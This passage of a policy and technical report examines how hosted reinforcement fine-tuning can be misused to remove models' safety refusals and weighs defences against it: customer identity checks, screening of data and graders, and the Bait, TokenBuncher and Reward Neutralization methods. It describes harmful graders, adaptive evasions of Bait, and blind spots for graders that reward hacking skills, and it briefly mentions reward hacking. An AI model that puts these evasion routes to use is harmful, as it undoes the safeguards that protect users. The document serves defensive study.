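| Assign a risk rating | Weigh the model's strength, the subject and whether the customer wants the weights | Past cases that show which customers are dangerous |
| Apply enhanced checks | Ask for a project plan, references or proof of permission to test a system | An agreed standard for a legitimate purpose |
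| Review over time | Compare each job with the stated purpose | The grader on Tinker, and all use after a download |

Risk rating is the hardest step to copy from banks, which can draw on decades of criminal cases. The evidence on harmful RFT comes from researchers' own attacks on models, so a provider that rates a university as safe and a new security firm as risky is guessing, however reasonable the guess sounds.

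In the last step, the provider may have an advantage over the bank. A bank can see that a customer paid a supplier but often can't see what the payment was for, whereas a fine-tuning provider can read the prompts and the model's answers. Suppose a hospital says it wants to train a model on billing codes, but its prompts are about breaking into networks. A security firm could have a good reason to use the same prompts. Coming from the hospital, they look suspicious because they don't match its stated purpose, and someone may have taken over its account.

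A customer can lie about their purpose. Egan and Heim acknowledge this difficulty for cloud companies, which rent out computing power and often promise not to look at what customers do with it. Some of these companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes looking technically impossible. Lying is riskier in hosted fine-tuning because the customer's prompts and answers also have to fit the lie.

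### Proposals to make the checks compulsory

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require companies that supply computing power for AI to run KYC checks. Their scheme would apply only to customers using at least as much computation as it took to train the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which they say cost about $50 million. A customer could repeat the $20 attack on Tinker many times and stay far below the threshold.

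Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with who was building the most powerful models. They deliberately accepted that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computation, because checking every customer would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. A government that wanted to extend KYC to fine-tuning would therefore have to remove the threshold, and would lose their main argument that the scheme would be cheap.

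In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule that would have made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign, but not American, customers who open or keep accounts. The Department of Commerce (2024) likened the programme to KYC. The duty would also have covered the companies' foreign resellers and customers' beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024).

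The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for such a duty to fill a "glaring gap" in oversight, and noted that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed one.

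The US government has moved faster on export controls. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which then went to the Senate. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export at the time, and the bill would let it license and penalise remote use of controlled technology.

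In November, without waiting for a new law, the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

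To comply, an operator must find out where its customer is based and who owns it, which are two of the things a bank asks. But the rule is about nationality and large amounts of computing power. A small fine-tuning job is unlikely to use enough computing power to qualify, and the rule doesn't cover an American who wants to remove a model's refusals.

All these measures also put the duty on whoever supplies the computing power. If a fine-tuning service rents processors from a cloud company, the cloud company's customer is the service, not the person who ordered the training. Egan and Heim suggest that suppliers could look into anyone their customers sublet computing power to. Giving the duty to the fine-tuning service would be simpler, because it deals with the person directly.

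### What an identity check achieves

The attack's low cost is an argument for checking identity, because having to show a passport may be the biggest obstacle the attacker faces. Someone acting on impulse or out of curiosity may well give up at that point, or switch to a smaller open-weight model that runs on a home computer.

Identity checks also help a provider recognise people it has already banned. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned person to return under a new company name. That person can still go to another provider. Egan and Heim propose that computing suppliers share information about customers who split their work between several companies, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing among competitors.

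A record of the customer's identity matters most after the customer downloads the trained model, because the provider can no longer monitor the model but can still tell investigators who downloaded it.

Front companies are the best-documented way around KYC in banking. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, and criminals were still hiding behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim report that this caused difficulties for FinCEN, the US Treasury office that enforces the KYC rules. From January 2024, FinCEN required companies themselves to disclose who controls them. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the firms the requirement was meant to cover. This history doesn't show how often front companies get through, but it suggests that an AI provider will not stop a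 well-organised group by checking a registration number and a selfie.

Other customers pass the check honestly, but their accounts are misused later. Anyone who steals or borrows a verified account's login details can submit a job in its name, and so can an employee of a respectable firm. Tinker gives organisations some protection, since administrators can limit who has access to each project and consult a log of activity, according to Thinking Machines' October 2026 anniversary post. But the customer has to use these tools, and the provider may need the customer's help to find out which employee ran a job.

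Resellers put another company between the provider and the user. Under Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), users reach its models through outside platforms, which hold the accounts under agreements that Thinking Machines is not a party to. These terms forbid fine-tuning, but if a provider sold RFT in the same way, it would depend on the platform to know who the customer was.

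Judging from how they work, identity checks should be most effective against people who act alone with little preparation, and least effective against groups with money and patience. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines describe what they ask for, but their descriptions don't include how many applicants they refuse or how many verified customers they later ban. Both figures would be needed to estimate a detection rate.

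### The cost to small firms and independent researchers

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of large customers, who could handle the paperwork, but fine-tuning attracts many small ones. An hour of a reviewer's time could cost more than a $20 job brings in, so a provider has a strong reason to automate the check and offer little help when it goes wrong.

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer in Taiwan described submitting a national identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the process. The developer then changed the account to match the name on a passport but couldn't try again, and received what looked like automated replies from support. One complaint doesn't show how common such failures are, but according to OpenAI's help page, staff cannot override a result and the company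 will not give further details of a decision. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts contact it, and can look at the records when it reviews an appeal.

In another forum thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, developers objected to giving identity documents and pictures of their faces to Persona, the outside company that runs the check. Anthropic, which also uses Persona, responds to such worries by leaving the images on Persona's systems and limiting by contract what its partners may do with the data. Researchers who study a provider's failings may also hesitate because the provider would know who they are.

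The checks also burden small, new companies more than large ones. A large company has a registration history and compliance staff, while a two-person security firm founded last month looks on paper much like a front company. Banks in a similar position have sometimes turned away whole groups of customers. A provider could avoid much of this by keeping the basic check light and asking for more only when a customer wants to train an especially capable model or download its weights. It could also accept a reference from a university or an established security firm in place of a long corporate record.

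## Inspecting the prompts and the grader before training

After accepting a customer, a provider gets its next chance to notice misuse when the customer submits a training job. Stopping the job then wastes little, because training has not yet used any computing time or changed the model. Microsoft and OpenAI both screen uploaded data automatically at this stage. Their guides to reinforcement fine-tuning mention no similar check on the grader, though the grader usually reveals more about the customer's aim than the data does.

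### Automatic screening of uploaded data

Before a job starts, Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds such content above a set severity level, the job fails, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing. Customers can't change the threshold, even if they have customized the filters on their finished models.

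None of these categories covers breaking into computers, so the scan seems poorly suited to detecting a customer who wants to train a model to do that. The guide dates from the GPT-4o era and doesn't mention RFT, and Microsoft may have widened the scan since.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the company screens both the training file and the smaller test file. The screening begins when the customer starts a job, and once a file passes, the customer can reuse it without waiting again. A provider that also reviewed graders would have to repeat the review whenever the grader changed, even if the file stayed the same.

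OpenAI allows up to 50,000 training examples but advises customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred. At ten seconds per prompt, a person could read 300 prompts in 50 minutes, but 50,000 would take about 139 hours. Checking every prompt in the largest files at a reasonable cost therefore requires software.

A rejection message that a customer copied into *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives some idea of OpenAI's criteria. It gave two possible reasons: the file contained "too many examples" that broke OpenAI's usage policies, or the file was an attempt to create outputs that would break them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few. This is sensible when a company's training data includes customer emails with an occasional insult, but Russinovich and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with only one prompt, so counting bad examples is a weak test for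 that kind of job.

The customer in the thread had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing. If that account is right, OpenAI screens files with something other than its public tool. That would make it hard for honest customers to find the offending lines, but also for malicious customers to check whether a file will pass before they upload it.

Neither company's guide reports how many harmful files the screening catches or how many legitimate ones it blocks. The screening should at least stop crude attempts. Huang and colleagues trained on plainly harmful requests, which an ordinary content classifier would probably flag.

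### What the file leaves out

Feng and colleagues accept that data filtering gives some protection against harmful SFT when a provider hosts the training. Their harmful reinforcement learning needed no example answers, so a filter could have checked only the questions.

How much an RFT file contains besides the prompts depends on the grader. In OpenAI's worked example about a company's security, each row has a question (such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?"), the correct label and a one-sentence explanation. The explanation is close to a finished answer, so a reviewer learns nearly as much from this file as from one for SFT. An arithmetic job needs only the correct number for each problem. If a model grades the answers from written instructions, the file may need no reference values.

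Whether a job is harmful can therefore depend on its grader. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained models on 6,000 synthetic prompts, using an internal version of its RFT service. The grader was another OpenAI model, o1, with instructions to reward either good or bad code and advice. Models trained with graders that rewarded good responses never picked up the wider misaligned behavior that the study was investigating. Anyone reading the grader's instructions could have told the two kinds of job apart before training began.

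Another limit of screening, which also applies to SFT, is that a dataset can be harmful even when each item in it looks harmless. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues) showed that checking samples one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse for this reason. A provider therefore has reason to consider the whole job, including the grader and the customer's stated purpose.

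### What a reviewer can learn from each type of grader

OpenAI's service is closing, but Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists nearly the same types of grader, with almost identical limits on code.

A string check is the easiest grader to review because it only looks for a certain text, which is often in the customer's file. In OpenAI's example, the grader compares the model's label with the label in the same row of the file, so a reviewer has to read both the grader and the file. The reviewer then knows exactly which answers will earn a reward but may not know what the customer wants them for.

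Text similarity graders use measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. The customer has to supply the reference text, so the provider can read in advance what the model will learn to write. A customer with harmful aims would lose the main convenience of RFT, because they would have to include the harmful answers in the job, where screening could find them.

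The instructions for a model grader usually reveal the most about what the customer is training for, since the customer has to explain to another model what makes an answer good. OpenAI's example defines five scores from 0 to 1, includes the fictional company's security policy, and shows how to score several sample answers, so a reviewer who read it would have little doubt about what the model was being trained to do.

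Vague instructions are harder to interpret, because they can come from a malicious customer who chose bland words deliberately or a careless one who may not have thought about refusals. If a firm's grader for a helpdesk assistant gives no marks for any refusal, a reviewer could point this out before training and suggest rewarding appropriate refusals. This may be the most useful thing a grader review can do, because an honest customer has good reason to take the advice.

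The provider can read the whole program of a Python grader but may struggle to understand it. The program can be up to 256 kB, enough for more than 6,000 lines of 40 characters. The libraries it uses give some idea of the subject. For example, OpenAI lets graders use RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, and a program that uses it probably scores molecules. The provider may need a chemist to work out which property of the molecules raises the score, and whether that property matters for a medicine or a poison.

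Running a grader program can be quicker than reading it. OpenAI lets customers test a grader on a sample answer before training, and a provider could do the same with its own test answers.

Combined graders use a formula to turn several scores into one reward, and the formula determines how each score affects the result. Suppose one part scores accuracy, another scores safety, and an answer gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for safety. The answer earns 0.5 if the formula averages the two scores, but 0 if it takes the lower one. A reviewer who saw only that the job included a safety score would not know whether an unsafe answer could still earn a reward.

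A language model could do much of this reading. It could compare the prompts, the grader and the stated purpose, describe in plain words what the training would reward, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Huang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested other defences, so it is unclear how well this would work.

AWS's *Abuse detection* describes a fully automated system for Amazon Bedrock, in which nobody at the company reviews customers' inputs or the models' outputs. If Amazon treats training files and graders the same way, it could not pass cases to a person and would have to rely on software for the whole judgement.

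### Restricting customers to readable graders

Allowing only graders that the provider can read is a safeguard even if nobody reads most of them, because customers have to leave a record of what they are rewarding on the provider's computers, where an investigator can find it later. The rule also keeps out judge models whose behavior the provider doesn't know. Microsoft's guide lists GPT-4o and o3-mini as permitted judges, and Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 in April. But a model the provider knows can still behave badly as a judge, as o1 did in OpenAI's experiment when it followed instructions to reward bad code.

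This safeguard gives legitimate customers less flexibility. OpenAI and Microsoft limit a grader's time, memory and network access, so it can't run a large simulation or consult a live database. Some companies also consider their scoring method a trade secret and would rather not share it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises customers that RFT is the wrong tool if they can't judge the answer with one of the available graders. In *Fine-tuning updates*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked to run graders on their own server and send the results to OpenAI.

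Providers have started to offer graders that run outside the training system. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes a beta version of OpenAI's RFT for agents in which the training system contacts a reward program, at an address the customer supplies, after each attempt at a task. Microsoft is privately testing an "endpoint grader" that works in a similar way. Microsoft recommends it to customers who need access to reference data for accurate scoring or want to write the grader in a language other than Python.

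Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, lets customers either upload their grading code or run it as a remote service. Amazon Bedrock runs the customer's grading code on Amazon's machines but allows it to call outside services. If an outside service does the scoring, Amazon could read the code and still not learn what earns a high reward.

On Tinker, the grader always runs on the customer's side. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, in ordinary reinforcement learning the customer's script instead sends the company each answer as a series of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The script also sends each token's advantage and the probability the model gave that token when writing it.

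If customers write their own loss function, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Thinking Machines' computers work out how probable the model finds each token and send these figures to the customer's script.
2. The script calculates the loss and how it would change if each figure changed.
3. The script sends back the results as weights on the tokens, and Thinking Machines' computers use them to calculate the update.

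Either way, Thinking Machines never receives the rule that produces the numbers, and it may not have a complete file of prompts to screen before training. It could ask customers to submit a copy of their grader, but it would need to check that the copy gave the same scores as the program in use.

### Legitimate jobs that look harmful

Even a provider that can read all of a job's data and its grader may not be able to tell what the job is for. Suppose a customer wants to train a model to find mistakes in software. The training file contains 500 short programs, each with a known flaw, and the prompts ask which line is at fault. The grader is a string check that gives 1 for the right line number and 0 for any other answer. A company checking its own software before release could submit this job, and so could an intruder looking for a way into someone else's. Thinking Machines forbids using its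 models to create malicious code, but a model that identifies faulty lines isn't creating malicious code.

Reading this job more closely will not help, because both customers could have written every word of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. If $H$ stands for a harmful aim, $L$ for a legitimate one and $e$ for the evidence, then

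$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(L\mid e)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid L)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely each kind of customer is to produce the evidence. If intruders and security teams are equally likely to submit this file and grader, the fraction is 1, and the provider has learned nothing about which kind of customer submitted them.

The provider would learn more by asking for something that an intruder would find harder to supply, such as proof that the customer owns the software it plans to examine or has permission to test it. Suppose that one in 100 such customers is an intruder, and that 90% of legitimate customers can supply this proof but only 10% of intruders can. The odds that a customer is an intruder start at 1 to 99. They fall to 1 to 891 if the customer supplies the proof and rise to 1 to 11 (a probability of about 8%) if it doesn't. These figures are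 invented, but if the real ones are similar, most customers without the proof would still be honest, so the provider should ask them more questions before it turns them away.

A security team usually wants to repair the flaws it finds, so a grader that also rewards working repairs fits the team's stated purpose better than one that rewards only successful break-ins. A customer who rewards only break-ins could still be legitimate, because companies also hire testers to break into their systems. The provider could also approve the job on condition that the trained model stays on the provider's servers, so that the provider could see whose software the customer later examines.

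OpenAI already uses information about customers this way in another field, the life sciences. Its *Safety checks* mentions a special access programme for customers in that field whose beneficial work depends on a less restricted service.

A company training a content filter has a different problem, because its purpose is harmless but its prompts look dangerous. A model can hardly learn to recognise threats without seeing any, and OpenAI lists enforcing content moderation policies among the uses of RFT. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Microsoft had approved Ayala's organisation to change the content filters on its finished models, but Microsoft's check on the training data still blocked the job for violent content. The organisation couldn't delete the flagged examples because it needed them to build a classifier.

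If such a customer uses RFT, the grader can remove most of the doubt. Suppose the file contains posts from an online forum, and each prompt asks whether to keep or remove a post. The grader gives 1 if the model agrees with the forum's moderators and 0 if it doesn't. Answering a dangerous question in one of the posts earns no reward, since only the label is scored. If the job also restricts the output to "keep" or "remove", the model can't write a harmful answer. The same posts would be much more worrying if the grader scored long replies to them.

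Real filters may need more than this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), rewarding only the correct label soon stopped improving the model. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model sometimes wrote almost nothing before giving the label. A developer therefore has good reason to reward the explanation too, which means allowing free text and probably using a model grader. The reviewer would then have to check that the grader's instructions reward explaining why a post breaks the rules rather than doing what the post asks. The customer's moderation policy and a sample of its moderators' past decisions would help with that.

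Safety researchers are harder to accommodate because some need to use harmful prompts with a grader that rewards compliance, to find out how easily a model loses its safeguards. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* warned that OpenAI's default moderation might interfere with some safety research, but suggested that OpenAI might agree to remove it. The prompts and grader in such a job can be identical to an attacker's, so the provider has to decide whether to allow it based on who the researchers are, what they plan to do with the model and whether they will let it stay on the provider's servers.

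## Testing the reward signal during training

A provider that can't read a customer's grader can still test it during training by sending it answers the provider has chosen and comparing the scores. In Bait, a defence Huang and colleagues propose, the provider mixes a few plainly harmful answers with those the model has written and sends them all for grading. If the harmful answers score at least as high on average as the rest, the provider treats the grader as harmful and reverses the rewards, so that training pushes the model away from the answers the customer wanted.

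### How Bait works

The provider first needs a supply of harmful answers. Before any customer's job begins, it trains a separate model, the Bait model, to comply with harmful requests. It then changes the training cycle as follows:

1. The model in training writes a group of answers to one of the customer's prompts. In the experiments, a group has 24 answers.
2. The provider replaces some of them, six by default, with the Bait model's answers to the same prompt.
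3. The customer's grader scores all 24. The provider keeps secret which six it inserted.
4. The provider takes the average reward of the six inserted answers and subtracts the average reward of the other 18.

Huang and colleagues call the result the reward divergence. If $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\varepsilon$ the number inserted, $B$ the set of inserted answers and $r_i$ the reward of answer $i$, then

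$$\delta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_{i \in B} r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{G-\varepsilon}\sum_{i \notin B} r_i$$

If the divergence is negative, training continues with the customer's rewards. If it is zero or positive, the provider negates every reward in the group. Either way, the model trains only on the 18 answers it wrote itself, because another model's text would bias the update.

| Prompt and grader | Average of 6 inserted answers | Average of 18 other answers | Divergence | Provider's response |
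|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum, graded for the right result | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | Keeps the rewards |
| A harmful request, graded for compliance | 8 | 1 | +7 | Reverses the rewards |
| A problem too hard for either model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reverses the rewards, with no effect |

Suppose two of the model's own 18 answers to the harmful request complied and received a reward of 9 each, while the other 16 were refusals and received 0, for an average of 1, as in the table. With the customer's rewards, each compliant answer would have an advantage of about +2.83 and each refusal about −0.35, so the model would quickly learn to comply. Reversing the rewards swaps the signs of these advantages, which makes the two compliant answers much less likely and the refusals slightly more likely.

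The hard problem also counts as a sign of a harmful grader, because its divergence is exactly zero, but reversing a set of zeros leaves it unchanged. The reversal is also harmless in any group in which the model's own answers all earn the same reward. Those rewards are still equal after the reversal, so the model learns nothing from the group, with or without Bait.

The published procedure inserts answers into only about half of the groups, chosen at random. It doesn't specify how the rule treats the other groups, which have no inserted answer to compare.

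### How well it protected the model

Tinker doesn't let customers change how it samples answers, so Huang and colleagues tested Bait on their own computers. In the main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one-fifth harmful requests and four-fifths a card game in which the model has to combine two numbers to make 12. They also tried two other ordinary tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model: doing household chores in a text game and shopping on a simulated website.

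| Ordinary task | Harmful score without Bait | Harmful score with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| Household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |

In the card game experiment, the model's harmful score before training was 6.75, so training with Bait barely changed it. The higher accuracy with Bait is probably due to chance, since the runs without it varied by about 4.5 points either way.

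Bait was less dependable on the other two tasks. The shopping score of 22.0 is an average of three runs with a spread of 14 points either way, so at least one run probably ended at 30 or above. Even 30 is only half of the attack's score without Bait, but a provider couldn't rely on Bait alone to keep such a model safe.

The method did not depend on knowing which harmful requests the attacker would use. When Huang and colleagues took attack prompts from two collections not used to train the Bait model, the harmful scores were 6.6 and 6.8, compared with about 14.5 and 18 without the defence. Bait also kept the score low whatever share of the prompts was harmful.

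Each round of training took 3.8% longer because the Bait model also had to write answers. Memory use rose by 46.7%, from 99.1 to 145.4 GB per processor, because the Bait model stayed loaded throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest loading it only when needed. A provider running many jobs at once could perhaps also share one Bait model among them, which would reduce the extra memory per job.

### Missed groups and false alarms

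Huang and colleagues counted errors by group, not by training job. Among the groups scored by the harmful grader, Bait missed fewer than 10% throughout training and about 5% on average. An adaptive attack raised the share of missed groups to about 30%, but this did not make the final model more harmful at the default setting of six inserted answers. With only one inserted answer, the same attack produced a harmful score of 13.7, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary attack, so a provider has good reason to insert several. The experiments tested only one adaptive attack, and a better one might do more damage.

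Bait made many more mistakes on the ordinary task, flagging about 75% of the card game groups early in training. At first the model could hardly ever solve the game, so nearly every answer earned zero and the divergence was zero too. These false positives did little harm, because reversing equal rewards changes nothing. When the model solved a problem that the Bait model got wrong, the divergence was negative and Bait left the customer's rewards unchanged, so the model could still learn from its early successes. The share of flagged groups fell as the model improved.

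This would work less well on a task that the model can already do some of the time. Suppose the model in training and the Bait model each have a 50% chance of solving a problem. The divergence would then be zero or positive in about 55% of groups. In most of those groups the model would have written both right and wrong answers, so the reversal would train it towards the wrong ones. An honest customer's model might then not improve at all. Many customers want to improve a model that is already fairly good at their task, so this case needs testing before a provider uses Bait on paying customers.

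False positives would also matter far more if each one raised an alert about the customer. Huang and colleagues trained on 16 prompts per round. If a provider tested every group in a legitimate card game job, about 12 of the 16 would raise an alert in the first round, and the customer would look like an attacker only because the task was hard.

To raise alerts, a provider would need a different rule from the one that reverses rewards. The rule could ignore groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and could wait until the inserted answers had outscored the rest across many groups. Huang and colleagues did not test such a rule, so Bait's detection and false positive rates for whole jobs are unknown.

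### A mathematical limit on misses

Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often Bait misses a harmful grader. Let $C$ be the highest possible reward, with zero as the lowest, and let $\beta$ be the expected divergence when the grader is harmful. Against an ordinary attack, the probability of a miss is

$$p_{\text{miss}} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

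Bait misses only if the divergence falls from $\beta$ to below zero, which requires the inserted answers to average at least $\beta/2$ less than expected or the other answers to average at least $\beta/2$ more. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, to limit the probability of each. Adding the two limits and rounding up gives the formula.

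With six inserted answers in a group of 24, a maximum reward of 10 and an expected divergence of 7, the limit is

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{6 \times 7^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right) = 2e^{-1.47} \approx 0.46$$

So the theorem guarantees only that Bait misses at most just under half of such groups, while in practice it missed about 5%. The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which rewards jump between 0 and 10. Rounding up loosens it further. An earlier line of the same proof gives a bound of about 24%, which is still nearly five times the measured rate.

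The formula is more useful for showing what would make Bait stronger or weaker. Pooling ten such groups would give a provider 60 inserted answers and lower the limit to less than one in a million, provided the rewards were independent and the expected divergence stayed at 7. Judging a whole job could therefore be much more reliable than judging a single group, at least against a customer who doesn't know about the check.

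However, the expected divergence may fall below 7. It depends on the model's own answers scoring badly under the harmful grader, and they will score better if the model starts to comply. With an expected divergence of 2, the formula gives about 1.77, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Reversing the rewards helps prevent this drop in divergence by keeping the model from complying. A provider that used Bait only to raise alerts, without reversing the rewards, would have to look for harmful graders early in the job.

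### Objections to using Bait on a real service

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while Tinker offers models with up to a trillion. The principle doesn't depend on model size, because the check measures the grader and not the model. But a larger model may write better answers from the start, which would change how they compare with the inserted answers. The Bait model might also have to be larger.

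The provider would also have to create and run a harmful model, which someone could steal or an insider could misuse. On a service like Tinker, the provider would send that model's answers to customers' computers. An ordinary arithmetic prompt would probably get nothing worse than a wrong sum, but a harmful prompt would get a harmful answer. The provider would therefore be giving its most dangerous text to the customers it trusts least, before they had trained anything. It could withhold answers on the most dangerous subjects, such as weapons, but then Bait would not test graders on them.

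This objection is weaker when the provider runs the grader itself, as OpenAI and Microsoft generally do, because the inserted answers don't have to leave the provider's computers. But such a provider can usually also read the grader, so it needs Bait less.

Tinker poses a further problem because the customer's script may send advantages instead of raw rewards. The check would work only if the script calculated them with the standard formula and returned one for every answer, and Tinker requires neither. That formula shifts and scales every reward in a group by the same amounts, so it doesn't change which answers have the higher average or, therefore, the sign of the divergence. Bait would also conflict with Thinking Machines' promise to carry out exactly the computation the customer specified, since the provider would be returning answers the model didn't write and altering the rewards. The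 company would have to change its terms and tell customers about the check.

The most serious gap is that Huang and colleagues tested graders that reward open compliance with harmful requests, but not graders that reward a dangerous skill. A grader for breaking into computer systems, for example, could give an answer 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward for harmful intent alone. If the Bait model's attempts mostly failed, the averages could easily be 0.1 for the inserted answers and 0.6 for the rest, as in the legitimate arithmetic job. Bait would then keep the rewards, and the model would go on learning to break into systems.

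Bait is therefore best suited to protecting a model's refusals. The provider doesn't have to judge the customer's motives to use it, which helps when a careless customer has written a grader that penalises every refusal. But it would also obstruct a safety researcher who had permission to remove refusals, unless the provider switched it off for that job.

### Models that resist harmful training

TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization train a model to answer harmful requests with nearly identical refusals, so that a harmful grader has no differences to reward. The provider does this before offering the model for training, so neither defence needs access to the customer's rewards. Both could therefore also protect models on Tinker.

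Feng and colleagues, who developed TokenBuncher, measure the variety in a model's answers by their entropy. If $p_v$ is the probability that the model writes token $v$ next, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Feng and colleagues prove that the strength of the training signal is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy of the model's token choices. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% chance of one and a 1% chance of the other gives about 0.06. If a defender cuts the average entropy to a hundredth of its original value, the upper limit on the signal falls to a tenth, whatever the grader rewards.

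Training a model to have low entropy on harmful requests gave little protection on its own. After a harmful reinforcement learning attack, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had a harmful score of 40.5% on HarmBench, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. The model had learned to answer consistently on the requests used in its defensive training, but some of its answers to other requests still varied, and the attack exploited that variation.

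TokenBuncher therefore also uses reinforcement learning for the defense. The defender trains the model on 10,000 harmful requests, with a reward that rises as the entropy of its answers falls. Because the model keeps writing new answers, the training also covers unusual cases that a fixed set of examples would leave out. On 800 ordinary questions, the reward instead penalizes departures from the model's original behavior.

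A second barrier, called the Token Noiser, trains the model to respond to harmful requests by putting 99% of the probability on the next token of its safe answer and spreading the remaining 1% at random over all other tokens. An attacker who pushes the model away from its refusals then moves probability onto those other tokens at random, and the model starts to write gibberish.

Feng and colleagues attacked protected versions of their three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The harmful score stayed below 2% on both HarmBench and StrongREJECT for every combination of model and algorithm. Their text gives an average of 0.28%, but the results they list average about 0.6%. With four older defences, which were designed to resist supervised fine-tuning, HarmBench scores were between 26.5% and 65%, and the protection was lost within 50 training steps.

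The protected models also gained no ability to help with harmful tasks. On WMDP-evil, the protected Qwen2.5-7B scored about 8% after the attack, compared with 65% for the unprotected version and 15% for the original model before any attack.

Protection slightly reduced the model's performance. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and on a test for excessive caution it complied with 96% of harmless requests, down from 98.4%. In tests, the protected 3-billion-parameter model could still learn new tasks through SFT or reinforcement learning at about the normal speed, and it remained protected afterwards. This matters to a provider that sells fine-tuning because its customers need a model they can train.

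Feng and colleagues also tried several attacks on their own defence. Most left the harmful score at around 3% or less, but it rose to about 14% when the attack used requests very different from those the defender had trained on. Adding some similar requests to the defensive training lowered the score to 0.5% or less. Some combined attacks could still recover harmful behaviour, though the model lost much of its general ability. Feng and colleagues warn against treating the method as a "silver bullet".

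Cao takes a simpler approach with Reward Neutralization. The defender trains the model to refuse harmful requests in as few words as possible, using a reward that penalises explanations and technical details even when they are part of a refusal. An attacker's grader then receives nearly identical answers that contain little to reward. The method needs only 60 to 80 prompts for each kind of harm.

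Cao tested it on the three models from the attack experiments and on two kinds of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. After 200 steps of harmful training, the protected models scored between 0 and 2.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.3 to 9.0 for the unprotected ones. The unprotected scores may exaggerate the danger, because the answer Cao prints from an unprotected model at step 185 is repetitive nonsense.

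The evidence for Reward Neutralization is thinner than for TokenBuncher. Cao used 20 test prompts for each kind of harm and trained the defence separately for each, so a provider would have to anticipate each kind of harm and train against it. Cao also does not report testing whether the protected models remained useful for ordinary work or could still learn from an honest customer. The defence would also make refusals less helpful to honest users, since an unexplained refusal is less useful than one that suggests a safe alternative.

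Neither method replaces monitoring. A protected model may defeat an attack without the provider noticing, so the customer could keep trying. A provider could look for jobs in which the model keeps giving the same short answer and the rewards never improve, but it would have to read the prompts to distinguish them from legitimate jobs that are too hard for the model.

TokenBuncher also leaves the harmful skill problem unsolved. It reduces variety only on requests that look harmful and deliberately preserves normal learning on everything else, so it isn't designed to interfere with a job that trains a model to find software flaws using plain technical prompts. The WMDP-evil result doesn't cover this case, because every question in that test states a malicious purpose.

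TokenBuncher and Bait might work well together, though nobody appears to have tested the combination. If a protected model kept refusing harmful requests throughout a job, its own answers would continue to score badly under a harmful grader, and the reward divergence would stay large.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

A provider that runs the training can also monitor the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. This is possible even on Tinker, where the provider cannot access the grader. Monitoring the text alone may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of models that exploit flaws in their reward, explains that a model can learn a bad behavior while its output changes very little by overall measures. Liu and colleagues found this with harmful training.

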